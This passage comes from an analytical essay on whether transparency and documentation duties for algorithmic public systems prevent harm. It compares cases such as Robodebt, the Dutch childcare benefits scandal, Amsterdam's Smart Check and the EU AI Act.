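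Money and staff are easier to trace than political attention. New York City allocated 3.2 million dollars to introduce restaurant grades, which increased its food safety budget by about 19 per cent. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ho, which found that grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. A benefits office could face the same trade-off. If checking a file takes 30 minutes and staff spent 100 hours on better notices instead, they would check 200 fewer files. If those files all came from self-employed applicants, for whom one recommendation in five is wrong, about 40 wrong recommendations would go unchecked.

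Whether transparency duties create an appearance of safety is harder to assess. Amsterdam tested Smart Check and found that it was biased, even though several reviewers had approved it. A city with less interest in testing might have relied on those approvals. The weak audits published under New York's hiring law are a more worrying precedent. Displacement is therefore a real risk, but nobody has shown that it is the usual result of transparency duties.

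### Finding faults before release

Defenders of transparency have a good reply to premise 2: a duty to document a system forces its maker to look for faults. The benefits vendor cannot honestly state how accurate its system is without testing it. If it also has to report accuracy for self-employed applicants, it will discover that one in five recommendations about them is wrong. It could then retrain the model before selling it, which is the kind of design change that product safety law puts first.

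Governments do not always run such tests voluntarily. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Neither could have written an honest report on bias without first testing for it.

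Critics can answthat testing prevents the harm and that the document only records the test results. A law could require the test directly and set a maximum error rate. That would be a stronger safety control, because a vendor could not report a bad result and still sell the system. But a regulator would need the results to enforce the limit, so this rule would also depend on transparency. Where nobody yet knows what limit to set, a duty to test and report can at least produce evidence for setting one.

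The reply also works only if the duty requires vendors to disclose the right facts. A vendor that reports a single error rate of 5 per cent may never measure the rate for self-employed applicants separately. Article 13 of the AI Act requires performance figures for particular groups only where appropriate, which leaves the vendor some room to decide which groups to check.

The answer to premise 3 is that if the right people learn about a fault before a system goes into use, they can act before it harms anyone. Suppose the vendor's tests reveal the errors about self-employed people and the office refuses to launch the system until the vendor has fixed them. That would prevent up to 200 wrong recommendations a month, or up to 2,400 in the first year. An auditor who found the same fault a year later could only help the office repair the damage.

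Knowing about a problem early is not enough to prevent harm, however. An Australian department had legal advice against income averaging before Robodebt began, but the scheme went ahead. Similarly, under the AI Act, the office's rights impact assessment can reach the authority early enough to stop a launch, but the Act does not require anyone to decide whether to stop it.

### What separates success from failure

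Four conditions explain most of the difference between these cases. Someone must look for the fault and find it. The finding must reach a person or body that can change the system. That person or body must have a strong enough reason to act, such as a legal duty, a likely penalty, lost revenue or a prior commitment. There must still be time to prevent the harm.

| Case | Who could see the problem | Who could change things | Their reason to act | Result |
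|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax officials, and later a daycare centre and the regulator | The tax authority | Weak at first, with political pressure to pursue fraud | Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers from 2014, the public by 2016 | Ministers and senior officials | Weak, since the scheme recovered money | Averaging continued until 2019 |
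| Smart Check | The city's analysts | The city | A commitment to cancel a biased system | The city stopped after a short pilot |
| Restaurant grades | Inspectors and diners | Restaurants | Higher revenue with an A | Higher scores, but a disputed effect on illness |
| Mortgage data | Campaigners and regulators | Banks | Regulators' approval for mergers | Better access for minority groups |

Transparency sometimes prevents direct harm. Amsterdam stopped using a biased model because officials who were prepared to cancel it saw its test results. Disclosure also seems to have helped reduce discrimination in American mortgage lending, although regulators' powers contributed.

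The objection is right that transparency alone does not prevent direct harm. In every successful case, someone had both the power to act and a reason to use it, and disclosure alone gave neither to an applicant, a daycare centre or the Participation Council. Robodebt is the clearest example, because its rule kept producing false debts for years even though anyone could check it with a calculator.

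The displacement claim is valid only as a warning about particular laws. The danger is greatest when disclosure is enough to keep an unsafe system in use, as when an employer can publish a poor audit and keep using the system. It is smaller when an authority can use the same information to restrict the system. The AI Act gives authorities that power, so the danger under the Act will depend largely on how often they use it.
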